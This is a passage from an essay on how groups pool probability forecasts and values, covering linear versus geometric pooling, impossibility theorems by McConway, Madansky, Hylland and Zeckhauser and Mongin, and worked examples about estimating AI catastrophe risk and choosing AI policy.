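The choice matters in a different way when the spread of numbers describes a single person's uncertainty. "Dissolving AI risk" produced many synthetic forecasts by randomly combining survey answers about the steps that could lead to a loss-of-control catastrophe. About a third of the forecasts put the risk below 1%, and 7.6% put it above 35%. The headline risk of 1.6% was calculated from the geometric mean of the odds, whereas the arithmetic mean of the forecasts was 9.65%.

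The geometric mean of the odds is the wrong way to combine forecasts when each gives the probability in a different world we might be living in. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you play a game with a 1% or a 49% chance of winning. Your overall chance of winning is 25%, the average of the two, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. You should accept a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose, because it is worth $5 on average. Someone who used 9% would expect to lose $11 and refuse. Similarly, if an adviser thinks the true risk of catastrophe from AI is equally likely to be 0.1% or 25%, her probability of catastrophe is 12.55%, not the 1.8% given by the geometric mean of the odds.

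The author replied that the full distribution mattered more than any summary of it, and that the synthetic forecasts came from people's opinions, for which the geometric mean has defenders. The first point is reasonable, but the second conflates two tasks that a critic of the estimate had separated. A group may use geometric pooling to combine different people's answers about each step of the estimate. Once it has a distribution that represents its own uncertainty about the risk, it should use the arithmetic mean of that distribution to decide what to do.

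### Tests on resolved questions

Researchers can compare pooling rules on questions whose answers are now known. They usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Several recent tests pooled the forecasts of AI models, and the choice between simple averages made little difference. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) formed 1,121 pairs from 70 AI forecasters and compared each pair with the best single forecaster in its comparison group, which was always stronger than either member. With the arithmetic mean, 6.2% of pairs matched that forecaster, and with the geometric mean of odds, 4.6% did. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combined five runs of one system, and averaging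 log odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the mean of ten forecasts scored 0.1140 and the median 0.1138.

The results for human forecasters vary more. On 899 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, Sevilla found that the geometric mean of odds scored 0.116 and the arithmetic mean 0.122, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally beat the mean in forecasting tournaments, probably because outliers affect the median less.

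Weights learned from past questions helped much more. When Peng and colleagues fitted the weights of a linear pool on half of each group's data, 28% of pairs matched the best forecaster on the other half. Douven asked 15 AI models 254 questions from a prediction market and trained two methods of combining their answers on the older questions. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, both methods beat every individual model and every simple average. The two methods, a neural network and a much simpler weighted formula, did about equally well.

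Some forecasters also "extremise" by multiplying the averaged log odds by a factor above one to allow for private evidence. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments. For the two advisers, a factor of 1.5 would lower the geometric pool from 1.8% to 0.25%, assuming a prior of 50%. With a prior of 1%, the same factor would raise the pool to 2.4%.

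These tests are a weak guide to unprecedented events. Most of their questions are about ordinary matters such as politics and finance, and the rules give similar results on many of them. In Sevilla's simulations, the two averages typically differed by no more than three percentage points when individual forecasts lay between 10% and 90%. The Brier score is also barely affected by errors among small probabilities. If the true risk were 1.8%, reporting 0.03% instead would add about 0.0003 to the expected score, a twentieth of the gap that Sevilla found on Metaculus. Learning weights requires many resolved questions from the same forecasters, and no one would be left to learn from a question about human extinction that resolved "yes".

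Averaging can't correct an error that everyone shares. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of gold-level performance by July 2025, which AI achieved. Any average of those two figures is under 9%. Across all the resolved questions, though, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual participants.

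### Choosing the weights

A group can set weights for fairness or expertise, or it can treat each weight as the probability that a particular member is the one who is right, as in the Cambridge example. The choice of weights affects the geometric rule more than the linear one in relative terms. If the sceptical adviser gets three quarters of the weight, the linear pool falls by half, from 12.6% to 6.3%, and the geometric pool falls by three quarters, from 1.8% to 0.4%.

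Dietrich and List point out that linear pooling doesn't let a group give each member more weight on the questions she knows best. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of catastrophe from technical failure at 10% and from deliberate misuse at 2%, while a security analyst puts them at 2% and 10%. Assume that at most one of these can happen. If the group uses the engineer's estimate for failure and the analyst's for misuse, it puts the chance of either catastrophe at 20%, even though both members put it at 12%. The group could avoid this conflict by dividing the problem into a chain, with the engineer estimating the chance that a dangerous system exists and the analyst estimating the chance of misuse if it does.

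Past accuracy, the obvious basis for weights, gives little guidance on AI catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart on the resolved questions, and individuals' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The experts did better than the superforecasters on four questions about AI progress, giving an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, compared with 9.7%. That is some reason to trust the experts more on how fast AI will advance, though all four results could have the same cause, which is that progress was faster than people expected. Predicting the speed of progress well also doesn't show that the experts can predict whether AI will be dangerous.

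Without a useful track record, a group has to set the weights by judgement, and it should check how much they affect the result. For the two advisers, raising the sceptic's weight from a quarter to three quarters lowers the linear pool from 19% to 6% and the geometric pool from 7% to 0.4%. If the same act is best at all of these probabilities, the group can decide without settling the weights.

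## Why no pooling rule meets every reasonable demand

The two advisers' pooled probability of catastrophe was 12.6% under linear pooling and 1.8% under geometric pooling. One way to choose between such rules is to list the group's demands and find which rules meet them. Dietrich and List point out that this lets a group judge one demand at a time instead of a whole formula. The five demands below all look reasonable, but no rule meets them all when there are three or more states.

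### Five demands

Unanimity preservation requires that if all the members have the same probabilities for everything, the group has them too. A group that overrode complete agreement could hardly claim to represent its members. Elkin and Pettigrew also give a stronger version, which requires the group to keep any probability that all the members share, even if they disagree about everything else.

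Eventwise independence requires the group's probability for an event to depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, a group has opinions about a coin toss and about global temperatures, and it would be odd if its probability of heads changed because members had changed their minds about the climate. Eventwise independence also lets a panel deal with one event at a time, and prevents anyone from changing the panel's probability for one event by adding other events to the agenda or removing them. Dietrich and List call this tactic agenda manipulation, and report that the statistician Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that a pooling rule is immune to it exactly when the rule satisfies eventwise independence.

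Non-dictatorship forbids dictatorships, which summarise a group's opinions badly outside special cases such as that of the intelligence chief who sees every report.

External Bayesianity requires that pooling and then updating on shared evidence give the same result as updating and then pooling. A person who learns that an event E has happened updates by replacing her probability for anything else with her earlier probability for it given E. The name comes from a 1964 paper by Albert Madansky, as Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) note in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*. The condition is desirable because a panel's conclusions shouldn't depend on whether a test result arrives the day before its meeting or the day after. This argument about order led Sevilla to favour the geometric mean of odds.

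Two events are independent for someone if learning that one has happened would not change her probability for the other. Preservation of probabilistic independence requires that if every member regards two events as independent, the group does too. (Despite the similar name, this condition is largely unrelated to eventwise independence.) Suppose an AI company relies on two safeguards, and all its engineers regard the two failures as independent. The company can then multiply the failure probabilities to get the chance that both fail, and it would be strange if pooling the engineers' opinions made the failures dependent when none of the engineers thought they were.

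### What eventwise independence rules out

Suppose two experts agree that an AI catastrophe has a 21% chance but disagree about the likely cause. Expert 1 mainly fears misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Expert 2 mainly fears misuse, in which people deliberately use a system to do harm. Assume at most one of these happens.

| | Misalignment | Misuse | No catastrophe |
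|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| Expert 2 | 1% | 20% | 79% |
| Linear pool | 10.5% | 10.5% | 79% |
| Geometric pool | 5.1% | 5.1% | 89.8% |

The geometric average of 20% and 1% is 4.5%, much closer to the lower number. The three geometric averages are therefore 4.5%, 4.5% and 79%, which sum to 88%. Rescaling them to 100% gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, about half the 21% on which both panel members agreed. If the panel had considered only whether a catastrophe would happen, and not the cause, geometric pooling would have given 21%.

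Whoever writes the list of questions could also use this to raise the pooled probability of catastrophe, by dividing the absence of catastrophe instead of dividing catastrophe into two causes. Suppose the panel treated catastrophe as a single state, and one expert gave 70% to an economic boom and 9% to stagnation while the other gave the reverse. Both experts would then give catastrophe 21%, but its geometric pool would be 29%. In general, the rule shifts probability from events whose details the members dispute to events on which they agree.

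Linear pooling gives 21% however the panel divides the question. János Aczél and Carl Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that if there are at least three states, the linear pooling rules are the only ones that satisfy both unanimity preservation and eventwise independence. Dietrich and List find this surprising, because eventwise independence seems to allow almost any formula, even a different one for each event.

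Wagner (2014) gives a short proof in the lecture *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*. Applied to the two experts, it starts by comparing them with an imaginary panel whose members both give misalignment 0%, misuse 21% and no catastrophe 79%. The experts and the imaginary panel give "no catastrophe" the same probabilities, so eventwise independence requires the same pooled probability for it in both cases. The pooled probabilities of misalignment and misuse must then also have the same sum in both cases. For the imaginary panel that sum is 21%, because its members agree. It must therefore be 21% for the two experts as well, which rules out geometric pooling.

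The general proof makes this comparison for every possible set of probabilities. Let f(x₁, x₂) be the group's probability for misalignment when the experts' probabilities are x₁ and x₂, and let g be the corresponding formula for misuse. Moving all of the experts' probability from misalignment to misuse must leave the total unchanged:

f(x₁, x₂) + g(y₁, y₂) = g(x₁ + y₁, x₂ + y₂)

Setting y₁ and y₂ to zero shows that f and g are the same formula. So the group has to treat all states alike, and its formula has to be additive, meaning that adding the inputs adds the outputs. The only additive formulas that never produce a negative probability are those that multiply each member's probability by a fixed weight and add the results. Unanimity preservation makes the weights sum to one, which gives linear pooling.

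Giving up unanimity preservation would hardly widen the choice of pooling rules. For continuous quantities such as dates and costs, Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) prove in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* that eventwise independence alone allows only linear pooling and mixtures of it with a fixed opinion that doesn't depend on the members' opinions.

Even linear pooling fails if the experts and the panel must all report whole percentages. The averages in the table are 10.5%, 10.5% and 79%, and rounding both halves up makes the total 101%. Rounding one up and the other down would fix the total but treat the two causes differently. Wagner reports a theorem, proved with Shattuck, which implies that no rounding scheme solves the problem. With three or more states and only whole percentages, a rule that satisfies eventwise independence and unanimity preservation must be a dictatorship.

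### What happens when evidence arrives

Suppose an AI company runs an alignment test, which checks whether a system behaves as its developers intend, and the system fails. Before the test, Expert 1 thought the system had an 80% chance of failing but that, if it failed, there was only a 10% chance of a catastrophe. Expert 2 put these chances at 10% and 60%.

If the experts update on the failed test first, their probabilities of catastrophe are 10% and 60%, which average to 35%. If the panel averages before the test, its probability of failure is 45%, and its probability of a failure followed by a catastrophe is 7%, the average of 8% (0.8 × 0.1) and 6% (0.1 × 0.6). Updating on the failed test then gives a probability of catastrophe of 7/45, or about 16%.

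The answers differ because expert 1 counts for more when the panel averages first. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem from 1968 by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa that gives the exact size of this effect. If P₁(E) and P₂(E) are the probabilities that the experts gave to the evidence, averaging and then updating is equivalent to updating and then averaging with a new weight for expert 1:

new w₁ = w₁P₁(E) / (w₁P₁(E) + w₂P₂(E))

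Expert 1 considered the failed test eight times as likely as expert 2 did, so the weights change from one half each to 8/9 and 1/9. The new average is 8/9 × 10% + 1/9 × 60%, which rounds to the 16% above.

When two experts' probabilities are averaged with fixed weights, pooling before updating on evidence gives the same result as pooling afterwards only if one expert has all the weight, both gave the evidence the same probability, or both reach the same probabilities after updating. This is the two-person case of Madansky's theorem. A pooling rule has to work whatever the experts believe, so a linear rule can satisfy external Bayesianity only by giving one expert all the weight, which makes it a dictatorship.

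These two theorems together imply that no pooling rule satisfies all four demands. With three or more states, unanimity preservation and eventwise independence require linear pooling. A linear rule satisfies external Bayesianity only if it gives one member all the weight, which non-dictatorship rules out.

A group that uses linear pooling anyway is open to manipulation. A company that wanted a low estimate could reveal the failed test only after the panel had pooled its opinions, and the result would be 16% instead of 35%. Dietrich and List warn about this kind of strategic disclosure, though they add that the person responsible might sincerely be trying to improve the group's opinion. The order of calculation also matters for the board that is liable if its degree of belief in a danger exceeded some threshold. If the threshold were 25%, the board's liability would depend on the order the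 court used.

The group could also lose money. Suppose it sells insurance that pays $100 if an accident follows a failed test and refunds the premium if the system passes. Suppose also that the experts' figures for catastrophe apply to the accident. Before the test, the group thinks $16 is a fair premium, but after a failure it would pay $35 to buy the policy back. A trader could buy the policy at the first price and sell it back at the second, making $19 whenever a system failed and losing nothing when one passed. Dietrich (2016) uses this type of argument in *A theory of Bayesian groups* and calls the inability to update properly "a death penalty for the averaging rule", at least for anyone who thinks groups should follow Bayes' rule.

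Geometric pooling gives a 29% probability of catastrophe whether the experts pool before or after updating on the failed test. After the update, their odds of catastrophe are 1 to 9 and 3 to 2, and the square root of the product is about 0.41. Pooling first gives the same odds, because updating only removes the states in which the system passed and doesn't alter the ratios between the others.

### Why the number of states matters

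The proof that only linear pooling works needs at least three states, because it moves probability between two of them while keeping the third fixed. With only two states, such as catastrophe and no catastrophe, eventwise independence requires little more than pooled probabilities that sum to one.

Geometric pooling then meets all four demands. The pooled odds are the geometric mean of the members' odds, so they depend only on the members' probabilities of catastrophe. If the members agree, the group agrees with them, and no single member decides the result. If shared evidence triples every member's odds, it also triples the geometric mean, so the order of pooling and updating makes no difference. The rule meets the demand about independent events trivially, since two uncertain events can't be independent when there are only two states.

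A group that needs only a single probability of catastrophe can therefore avoid the impossibility, but a group that has to choose a policy usually needs to distinguish more outcomes. Better security might prevent misuse without reducing misalignment, so a government deciding whether to require it needs separate probabilities for the two. A group planning how to respond to a test has to consider four states, because catastrophe may or may not follow either a pass or a failure.

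The government could pool each yes-or-no question separately, but its answers would be inconsistent. For the two experts who disagreed about causes, the geometric mean of odds gives a 21% chance of catastrophe but only 4.8% each for misalignment and misuse, the only ways a catastrophe can happen.

### Two independent safeguards

Suppose two experts both think that two safeguards would fail independently. One puts each safeguard's chance of failure at 50% and the other puts it at 10%, so their probabilities that both fail are 25% and 1%. An equally weighted linear pool gives 30% for each safeguard and 13% for both failing. If the group thought the failures independent, it would put the chance of both at 30% × 30% = 9%. Instead, the failure of one safeguard raises the group's probability that the other fails from 30% to 43%, although neither expert sees any connection between them.

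For two experts, a little algebra gives the size of the gap:

pooled joint probability − product of pooled probabilities = w₁w₂(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the experts' probabilities that one safeguard fails, and b₁ and b₂ are their probabilities that the other fails. In the example, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04, which is the difference between 13% and 9%. The difference is zero only if one expert has all the weight or the experts agree about at least one safeguard.

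Geometric pooling, by contrast, keeps the two safeguards independent. It gives each a 25% chance of failing and puts the chance of both failing at 6.25%, which is 25% × 25%. Koliander and colleagues prove that geometric pooling preserves independence whenever each member's whole probability assignment is a product of separate parts, as it is when the only question is which safeguards fail.

Adding a further question can make the geometric pool lose an independence that both experts accept. Suppose both now think each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, independently, so they agree that both fail with probability 25%. They disagree only about what happens if both fail. One expects misalignment in 80% of those cases and misuse in the other 20%, and the other expects the reverse. The geometric pool reduces the probability of events whose details are in dispute, so it gives each safeguard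 a 47.4% chance of failing and both a 21.1% chance of failing together. If the failures were still independent, the chance of both would be 22.4%.

This example has five states. In 1987 Christian Genest and Wagner proved that with five or more states, only dictatorships, within a large class of plausible rules, preserve every independence judgement that the members share. Dietrich and List note that all non-dictatorial linear, geometric and multiplicative rules fail to do so.

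The table shows which demands each rule meets when the number of states is unrestricted. The first two columns also assume that at least two members have some weight.

| Demand | Linear | Geometric | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity preservation | yes | yes | yes |
| Eventwise independence | yes | no | yes |
| Non-dictatorship | yes | yes | no |
| External Bayesianity | no | yes | yes |
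| Preservation of probabilistic independence | no | sometimes | yes |

### Which demands a group can give up

Eventwise independence applies to every event that the group can describe, including artificial combinations. Dietrich and List see no reason why a group's probability for "snow or wind" should depend only on the members' probabilities for that combination, when the group could also look at what they think about snow and about wind. Their later paper, *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (2017), considers groups that don't need probabilities for such combinations. But for many lists of events that leave these combinations out, the group must still use linear pooling if it is to satisfy eventwise independence and respect its members' shared certainties.

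"Misalignment or misuse" is also a combination of events, and the experts' agreement on 21% was partly a coincidence. If each expert's 1% reflects real knowledge that one route to catastrophe is very unlikely, the total risk is lower than either expert thinks, and the geometric pool's 10% is sensible. If the 1% figures are overconfident, 10% is much too low. But a government has good reason to care about the total risk of catastrophe, unlike the chance of "snow or wind", and it would struggle to explain why it had halved a figure that all its experts accepted. Eventwise independence is therefore a reasonable demand only for the few events that matter to a decision.

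Elkin and Pettigrew are willing to give up external Bayesianity. They imagine two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. They then read in a newspaper that Sugar won. Daniel now has the better record, so it seems right to give him more weight when pooling their opinions about today's race. External Bayesianity, as Elkin and Pettigrew understand it, would keep the weights the same. Raiffa's formula gives the size of the shift in weight, and a group that follows it can use a linear pool and still get the same answer whether it pools before or after updating.

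This works well if each weight represents the probability that a particular expert is right, as in the Cambridge example. But the group has to remember what everyone predicted, because the members' current opinions no longer determine the group's. A single result can also shift the weights a lot. Expert 1 ends up with 89% of the weight in the group's estimate of catastrophe because she expected the alignment test to fail, but that prediction may show little about whether she understands what failures lead to. The shift is more convincing when both of an expert's predictions come from the same theory of how AI systems behave.

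External Bayesianity concerns evidence that everyone shares. When only one member has learned something, the group should respond as if it had learned the same thing, and Dietrich proves that no rule can always respond correctly in both cases. Suppose a group of two uses weighted geometric pooling for the probability of catastrophe, and a report triples the odds for anyone who reads it. If both members read it, the pooled odds triple only if the two weights sum to one. If just one member reads it, they triple only if that member's weight is one. Since either member might read it alone, both weights would have to be one, but then they would sum to two. The problem arises with evidence to which the group had assigned no prior probability, and Dietrich points out that such evidence is common because groups assign probabilities to far fewer events than their members do. In practice, a group has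 to keep track of which members have seen which evidence.

A pooling rule also shouldn't have to preserve every judgement of independence that the group's members share. When someone rolls a fair die, "the number is even" and "the number is below three" are independent, because half of the numbers below three are even, as are half of all six numbers. "The number is even" and "the number is below four" are not independent. Nothing about how dice work explains the difference, and a slight bias in the die could remove the independence. [*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*] similarly objects that independence between events built from long strings of "and", "or" and "not" is of little use to anyone modelling the problem. Dietrich and List think a group should preserve only those judgements of independence that reflect causes.

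*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) also defines weaker demands, one of which covers only the basic events in a model, not their combinations.

If separate teams built the two safeguards on different principles, their independence does have a causal basis. Even so, the linear pool's 13% may be the better estimate. An engineer might be unsure whether safeguards of this kind fail 50% or 10% of the time, and think both equally likely. She doesn't think one failure would cause the other, but one failure would be evidence that the rate is 50%, so her probability that both fail is 13%. A company that insisted on 9% would ignore the possibility that its pessimistic expert is right about both safeguards.

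Elkin and Pettigrew regard this violation as more serious than the failure of external Bayesianity. They cite an argument by Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli that a group that doesn't preserve independence will accept a set of bets on which it is certain to lose. But a linear pool is a consistent assignment of probabilities, so a group that uses it to price all its bets at a single time can't be certain to lose. To face a certain loss, the group would have to price some of the bets differently, for instance by multiplying the two failure probabilities as if the failures were independent.

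### Pooling only the premises

A group can also restrict eventwise independence to a few basic events, an idea Dietrich and List (2017) develop in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*. The group chooses some events as premises, pools the members' probabilities for each one, and works out the probabilities of other events from those. Dietrich and List argue that people often form their beliefs in this order, so a person's opinion about "rain and heat" adds little once we know what she thinks about rain, heat and how they are related. The method also lets a group reason from premises to conclusions as an individual would.

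The group treats the failure of each safeguard as a premise and averages the experts' probabilities to get 30% for each. Both experts say the failures are independent, so the group multiplies these averages to get a 9% probability that both safeguards fail. Unlike ordinary linear pooling, this method can give members different weights on different premises. But if the group must also respect shared certainties about combinations of premises, and there are three or more logically unrelated premises, it has to average the probabilities for every premise and give each member the same weight on all of them.

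However, the group may reject a probability on which everyone agrees. Suppose a catastrophe requires both that a company builds a dangerous system and that its safeguards fail, and two experts think these events are independent. One expert gives them probabilities of 80% and 10%, and the other gives 10% and 80%, so both put the probability of catastrophe at 8%. The group averages the experts' probabilities for each event, getting 45% for both, and multiplies them to put the probability of catastrophe at about 20%.

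Dietrich and List reply that a consensus on a derived event can be spurious, because the members may agree on the conclusion while disagreeing about everything that supports it. Whether 8% or 20% is better depends on how expertise is distributed. If one expert is right about both premises, the answer is 8% whichever expert it is. If being right about one premise is unrelated to being right about the other, there are four equally likely combinations of the experts' estimates, which give the event probabilities of 8%, 8%, 64% and 1%, an average of 20%. The first assumption fits an engineer who understands AI systems in general and may well be right about both premises or wrong about both. The second is more natural when the premises belong to different fields, such as the technical difficulty of alignment and the likely behaviour of governments.

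A group can extend the method to the alignment test by directly pooling the experts' answers to the question "how likely is catastrophe if the system fails?" The average is 35% both before and after the test, so the company gains nothing by delaying the result. But the group also puts the chance of failing the test at 45%, so its probability of a failure followed by a catastrophe is 45% × 35%, or about 16%, while the experts put it at 8% and 6%. The order of pooling and updating could also still matter for evidence the group had not planned for.

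Panel members can manipulate the result through their choice of premises. Dietrich and List admit that no purely formal test separates basic events from derived ones. They suggest counting an event as basic if a sentence without words like "and" or "or" can express it, but which events qualify depends on the language the group uses. "An AI catastrophe happens" passes that test. A panel that took it as a premise would report 8%, while a panel that started from the two conditions would report 20%. A panel should therefore settle its premises before any member reveals a probability, when nobody can tell which choice would favour their side.

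## Mongin's theorem on combining beliefs and values

A group that has settled on a probability of catastrophe still has to decide how bad catastrophe would be compared with the alternatives. That causes little trouble if its members share their probabilities, but if they disagree about both probabilities and values, the group faces the conflict Mongin found between maximising expected utility and respecting unanimous preferences.

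### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi studied groups whose members accept the same probabilities for everything, as gamblers do with a fair die. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, restates the result. Suppose that the members and the group all maximise expected utility, and that the group prefers one lottery to another whenever every member does. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

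U₀ = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

The argument is easiest to follow for a group that is also indifferent whenever all its members are. Its utility for a lottery can then depend only on the members' expected utilities. Tossing a fair coin to choose between two lotteries gives each member the average of her expected utilities from the two, and the same holds for the group. Averaging the members' utilities must therefore average the group's utility too, so the group's utility has to be a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* sets out how the weights depend on the version of the Pareto principle. Respecting unanimous indifference alone allows negative weights, while the strong Pareto principle makes every weight positive.

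The theorem doesn't fix the sizes of the weights, which depend on how the group lines up its members' utility scales. Philosophers and economists disagree about the theorem's ethical meaning, a debate that *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) traces from the 1970s onwards. Peter Diamond raised an objection about fairness in 1967. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and is indifferent between giving it to either of two patients. A weighted sum makes the hospital indifferent between picking a patient and tossing a coin, although many people think the coin is fairer.

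Harsanyi thought that people's beliefs differ because their information differs, so rational people who knew the same things would believe the same things. Metschl, in *Agents in Discord*, notes that a theorem of Robert Aumann's supports this view. If people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities are common knowledge, then their current probabilities must be equal. Metschl replies that groups often have to decide before the necessary information exists. AI poses a further difficulty because the two camps in the adversarial collaboration didn't start from the same probabilities, and eight weeks of discussion barely changed their views.

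### The halt-treaty example

Suppose two members of an international council must choose between a treaty that halts the development of advanced AI and a scheme for licensing it. Both give a flourishing future with advanced AI a utility of 1 and extinction a utility of 0. Each gives the continuation of the present a utility s between 0 and 1, but their values of s differ.

The results of each policy depend on whether governments can monitor AI development. If monitoring works, the treaty preserves the present. If it fails, countries cheat, the treaty collapses and someone builds advanced AI. Under licensing, developers build advanced AI if monitoring works, because inspectors can approve projects. If it fails, no project qualifies for a licence, and the example assumes that nobody builds without one. Both members think building has a 55% chance of leading to flourishing and a 45% chance of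 leading to extinction, so building is worth 0.55 to each of them.

| Act | Monitoring works | Monitoring fails |
|---|---|---|
| Halt treaty | the present: s | building: 0.55 |
| Licensing | building: 0.55 | the present: s |

Member 1 gives the present a utility of 0.9 and thinks monitoring has a 70% chance of working, so the treaty is worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.795 to this member. Member 2 gives the present a utility of only 0.3 and thinks monitoring has only a 10% chance of working, so the treaty is worth 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.525.

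| | Probability that monitoring works | Utility of the present | Treaty | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.795 | 0.655 |
| Member 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.325 |
| Averaged beliefs and values | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Both members prefer the treaty, but a council that averages their beliefs and their values prefers licensing. The members had opposite reasons for agreeing. Member 1 likes the present and expects the treaty to preserve it, while member 2 would rather gamble on building and expects the treaty to collapse. (Whether a group should respect an agreement of this kind is the subject of the next section.)

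A little algebra shows how averaging reverses the preference. If p is the probability that monitoring works, then

EU(treaty) − EU(licensing) = (2p − 1)(s − 0.55)

The treaty is better if the two brackets have the same sign. Both are positive for member 1 and both are negative for member 2, so both members prefer the treaty. When their probabilities and utilities are averaged, the probability is 0.4, which is below one half and makes one bracket negative. The average utility of the present is 0.6, which is above 0.55 and makes the other bracket positive. The signs now differ, so licensing is better.

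If the members shared their beliefs, the council could not overrule a preference they both held. Suppose both gave monitoring a 40% chance. Member 1 would then prefer licensing, by 0.76 to 0.69, and member 2 would prefer the treaty, by 0.45 to 0.40. The averages of these expected utilities are 0.58 for licensing and 0.57 for the treaty, the same as the council gets by averaging utilities first. The council would still choose licensing, but only member 2 would prefer the treaty.

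Groups deciding about AI can face the conflict even when nobody wants extinction. These two members rank all three outcomes in the same order and still run into it. The conflict also remains if extinction is much worse for both of them. Suppose member 1 would give up the present only for at least a 99% chance of flourishing, and member 2 only for at least a 90% chance, so that s is 0.99 and 0.9. If building had a 94% chance of success, both would prefer the treaty with their original beliefs about monitoring, but a council that averaged would again prefer licensing, by a small margin.

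A shared ranking would be enough if there were only two possible outcomes, because everyone's utilities could be set to 0 for extinction and 1 for flourishing. The conflict arises only when there is a third outcome and people disagree about where its utility falls between those two. A council that discussed only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" would hide this disagreement by treating flourishing and the present as one outcome.

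Changing the weights does not solve the problem either. If member 1 has three quarters of the weight on both beliefs and values, p is 0.55 and s is 0.75, so the council prefers the treaty, as its members do. But the conflict returns with a weaker treaty that has a one-in-three chance of collapsing into building even if monitoring works. Both members prefer this treaty to licensing, member 1 by 0.713 to 0.655 and member 2 by 0.533 to 0.325, but the reweighted council prefers licensing by 0.640 to 0.623.

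### From Raiffa to Mongin

In 1968, Raiffa published what Metschl regards as the classic example of this problem, in which a neutral decision-maker consults a panel of experts. In Metschl's modified version, Alice and Bob must choose between two acts, x and y, and there are two possible states.

| | Probability of state 1 | x in state 1 | x in state 2 | y in state 1 | y in state 2 | EU of x | EU of y |
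|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Bob | 0.7 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Averages | 0.45 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer y, but x scores clearly higher on their averages. They also want nearly opposite things, unlike the two council members. Choosing y in state 1 gives Alice her worst outcome and Bob one of his two best.

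Seaver (1976), in *Assessment of Group Preferences and Group Uncertainty for Decision Making*, points out that this problem extends beyond averaging, and quotes a theorem of Richard Zeckhauser's that Raiffa had reported without a proof. For any procedure that combines probabilities and utilities separately and doesn't let one person dictate both, "you can always concoct an example" in which the experts agree on an act and the procedure selects a different one. Michael Bacharach proved a similar theorem in *Group Decisions in the Face of Differences of Opinion* (1975), which also derives linear pooling from two sets of conditions on how a group ranks acts.

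Hylland and Zeckhauser published a full proof of a related result in 1979. They consider procedures that work whatever the members believe and value, combine beliefs and values separately, and adopt any beliefs that all members share. If such a procedure never overrides a unanimous preference, the group's beliefs must come from a single member.

Taking beliefs from one member is not enough to solve the problem. Suppose the council adopts member 1's 70% for monitoring but averages the members' utilities for the present to get 0.6. It would then choose the treaty in the original example. But if building were worth 0.75 instead of 0.55, the council would prefer licensing, by 0.705 to 0.645, even though both members would still prefer the treaty. To respect every unanimous preference, the council would have to take its values from member 1 too.

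Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that any two people with different probabilities and different utilities face this problem. Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) extended the analysis to larger groups. Both theorems start from one fixed set of members, whereas Hylland and Zeckhauser studied procedures that must handle every possible set. A board could therefore object that Hylland and Zeckhauser's result depends on combinations of opinion that its own members don't hold. That objection fails against Mongin's theorem, which applies to the board's actual members if their opinions are diverse enough.

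Mongin also drops the assumption that the group combines beliefs and values separately. He requires only that the group's final preferences fit some assignment of probabilities and utilities, however the group arrived at them. So a group can't avoid the result by letting its members' values influence its probabilities.

| Theorem | Members | Demands on the group | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979 | all possible beliefs and values | separate aggregation, agreement with shared beliefs, Pareto | one member dictates the group's beliefs |
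| Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish, 1989 | two given people who differ in both | expected utility, Pareto | the group copies one person, or no solution exists |
| Mongin, 1995 | any given group with enough diversity | expected utility, Pareto | the group copies one member, or no solution exists |

The theorems of 1989 and 1995 also use different accounts of expected utility. Mongin used Leonard Savage's, which derives a person's probabilities and utilities from their choices between acts and requires events that can be divided as finely as one likes. The 1989 theorem follows the tradition of Francis Anscombe and Aumann, which needs only a few states and allows an outcome to be a lottery with known odds, like the council's gamble on building. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin proved his theorem again in this second setting, with parallel results, so the conflict doesn't depend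 on which of the two accounts one uses.

### A proof for two members

Part of Harsanyi's argument still works when beliefs differ. Whatever a member believes, her expected utility for a coin toss between two acts is the average of her expected utilities for those acts. The Pareto principle therefore makes the group's expected utility for every act a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. But this sum may not correspond to any single set of probabilities and utilities.

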